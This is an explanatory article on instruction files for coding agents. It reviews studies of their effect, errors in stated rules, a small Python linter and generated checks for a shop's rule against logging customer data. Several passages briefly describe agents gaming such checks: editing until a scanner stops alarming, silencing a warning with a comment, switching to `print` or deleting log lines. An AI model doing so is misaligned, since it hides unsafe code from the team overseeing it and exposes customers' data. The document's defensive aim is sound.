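Agents can follow an instruction file without solving more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues found that files written by developers raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average, while files generated by a model lowered it by 0.5 points on well-known projects and 2 points on smaller ones. None of these three differences was statistically significant.

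The files raised the average cost per task, by 20% to 23% when they were generated and by about 19% when developers wrote them. Agents with a file ran more tests, searched more and read more of the repository. Many files describe the repository's layout, but these descriptions didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that agents can't learn from the project's other documentation, such as unusual conventions. A rule to use `log_event` fits that description.

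*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success. The study compared 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks, giving the agents no instruction file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of notes to consult when needed. Claude Code's success rate was between 53% and 56% in every condition, and Codex's was between 53% and 59%. With so few tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time, so moderate effects remain possible.

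Khatri examined runs that had narrowly failed and found design and implementation errors rather than missing facts about the repository. In one run, the agent built the required optimization but introduced a bug that an instruction file could hardly have prevented.

In one of the projects, Claude Code behaved differently with the file, but its success rate did not change. The file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This difference comes from only a few tasks and could be chance, but it is what the warning was meant to achieve.

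These success rates are almost irrelevant to the shop, because the functional test passes whichever logger the code calls. A team that judged its instruction file by the number of tasks solved might delete the logging rule as useless. To tell whether the rule works, the team would need to count how many new log calls use the project's logger.

### Rules that the code already breaks

Instruction files can be wrong, and agents get little indication when they are. Ghimire and Damian checked instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. They examined 41,090 references to files and folders and 184 *dependency rules*, which state what one part of a program may import from another.

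The references were mostly accurate. About 5% pointed to something the researchers couldn't find, but they estimate that only 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files. When a code change made a reference outdated, developers eventually corrected it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. Ghimire and Damian also cite a study that found outdated names of code elements in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. The two results are compatible because a single outdated name was enough for a repository to be counted.

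The dependency rules were less reliable. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all of these stayed broken. The violations were usually in older code. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has.

The shop would have this problem as soon as it wrote its logging rule, because `refund` already breaks that rule. An agent working on `charge` would read the rule in the instruction file and then see a counterexample in the code. None of these studies tests whether a written rule stops models from copying such examples, so it would be safer for the shop to fix `refund` first.

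A false description of a helper could do more harm than an outdated name. If the shop renamed `log_event` without updating the file, an agent that imported the old name would get an error. But if the shop wrongly wrote in the file that `log_event` masks all customer data, an agent could log a full phone number without getting an error.

Ghimire and Damian also checked whether new commits broke the rules. Of the commits with signs of an agent's involvement, 0.29% did, compared with 0.16% of other commits. With only 14 violations among 7,480 commits, that difference could easily be chance. The low rates don't show that agents were following the rules, since most commits may have had no occasion to break one.

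### Turning the rule into a check

A *linter* is a program that checks source code against a set of rules without running it. The shop could write a small one for its logging rule:

```python
import ast, sys

for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(open(path).read())):
        names = []
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names = [a.name for a in node.names]
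        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            names = [node.module]
        if "logging" in names and not path.endswith("safeguards.py"):
            print(f"{path}:{node.lineno}: only safeguards.py may "
                  "import logging; use log_event")
```

Unlike an agent, the linter applies the rule the same way to the first function and the fiftieth. It would immediately report the payments file, because `refund` needs the `logging` import. If the shop silenced that warning by checking only new lines, the linter would miss a new `logging.error` call in the same file, since the import line is old. Until someone fixes `refund`, the shop would need to check the calls themselves.

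*ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that generates checks from an instruction file. It splits the file into individual rules and keeps the headings above each one, so a rule under "Payments" keeps its scope. A language model then refines the rules, and the system turns them into Python checks that run while the agent works. When the file changes, the system regenerates only the affected checks.

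*ContextCov* distinguishes four kinds of rules, which need different checks. In the shop, they might look like this:

| Rule | How the system would check it |
|---|---|
| Run the payment tests before committing | Intercept the agent's commands |
| Never call `reveal()` inside a log call | Analyze the structure of the code |
| Only `safeguards.py` may import `logging` | Analyze which files depend on which |
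| Log only the customer data that support staff need | Ask a language model to judge |

The first three have definite answers. The fourth depends on judgment, so a check of it can fail in much the same way as the model that wrote the code. The generated checks can also be wrong. A check might ban `logging.error` but not `logging.warning`, and the team would believe that the check enforced the whole rule.

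A correct check can still miss unsafe code. The table shows which log calls the shop's linter would reject, on its own and with a type checker and the narrower `log_failure` function. The last column assumes `log_failure` replaces `log_event` for failed payments, so code outside the safeguards file can no longer call `log_event` directly.

| New code | Linter alone | Linter, type checker and `log_failure` |
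|---|---|---|
| Plain logger call | rejects | rejects |
| Masking written by hand, then a plain logger call | rejects | rejects |
| Project's logger, token unwrapped | accepts | rejects |
| Project's logger, email passed as `customer` | accepts | rejects |
| Project's logger, email inside the `reason` text | accepts | accepts |
| `print(p.email)` | accepts | accepts |

The call with the email address in the reason is a misuse that type-checks:

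```python
log_failure(payment_id=p.id, email=p.email, token=p.token,
            reason=f"{err.code} for {p.email}")
```

Every argument has the right type, but the log entry contains the address twice, once masked and once in full. The shop could prevent this by giving email addresses their own wrapper type, which would also print a mask inside the reason. It could also add `print` to the linter's rules. An agent could still unwrap a value before logging it, or silence the warning with a comment.

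General security scanners have a harder job than this linter because they must work out whether data can reach a dangerous operation. Yu and colleagues ran such scanners on code known to be either vulnerable or repaired. The scanners missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the repaired ones. Yu and colleagues also warn that judging code by static analysis alone favors code that merely contains defensive patterns. An agent that keeps editing until a scanner raises no alarms could produce such code. Even dependency checks are imperfect. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten tools found an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code.

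### When the agent sees the result

A check can run while the agent is working or after it has finished, as part of the tests that every proposed change must pass. To run checks during the work, many agent systems have *hooks*, which run a team's own commands at set points in a session. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had copied the names of Claude Code's hooks exactly, and that agent systems were moving rules about behavior from prompts into configuration. McMillan recommends using hooks to repeat a rule during the session and linters to catch what the agent still misses, but his experiment didn't test either.

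An early warning should be more useful than a late one, because the agent can fix its first bad log call before copying it into later functions. The wording probably matters too. "Import not allowed" might lead an agent to switch from `logging` to `print`, whereas the shop's message includes the name of the function to use instead. That message doesn't include the requirement to put the address in a field called `email`, so the agent would also need to read the helper or its description.

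That is one reason to keep a rule in the instruction file even when a linter enforces it. dos Santos and colleagues count this repetition as a mistake, and they found it in the instruction files of 62 of 100 popular projects. Their argument is convincing for indentation and import order, which a formatter can fix without the model's help. But a linter can't fix a log call automatically, because someone has to decide which fields to pass.

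None of these studies measures how often a linter or compiler message leads an agent to a project's own helper. A useful experiment would give agents the shop's rule in the prompt, as an automatic check, or both, and record what they did after each warning. They might switch to `log_event`, use `print`, silence the warning or delete the log line. The last three would leave the shop's log entry missing or unprotected.
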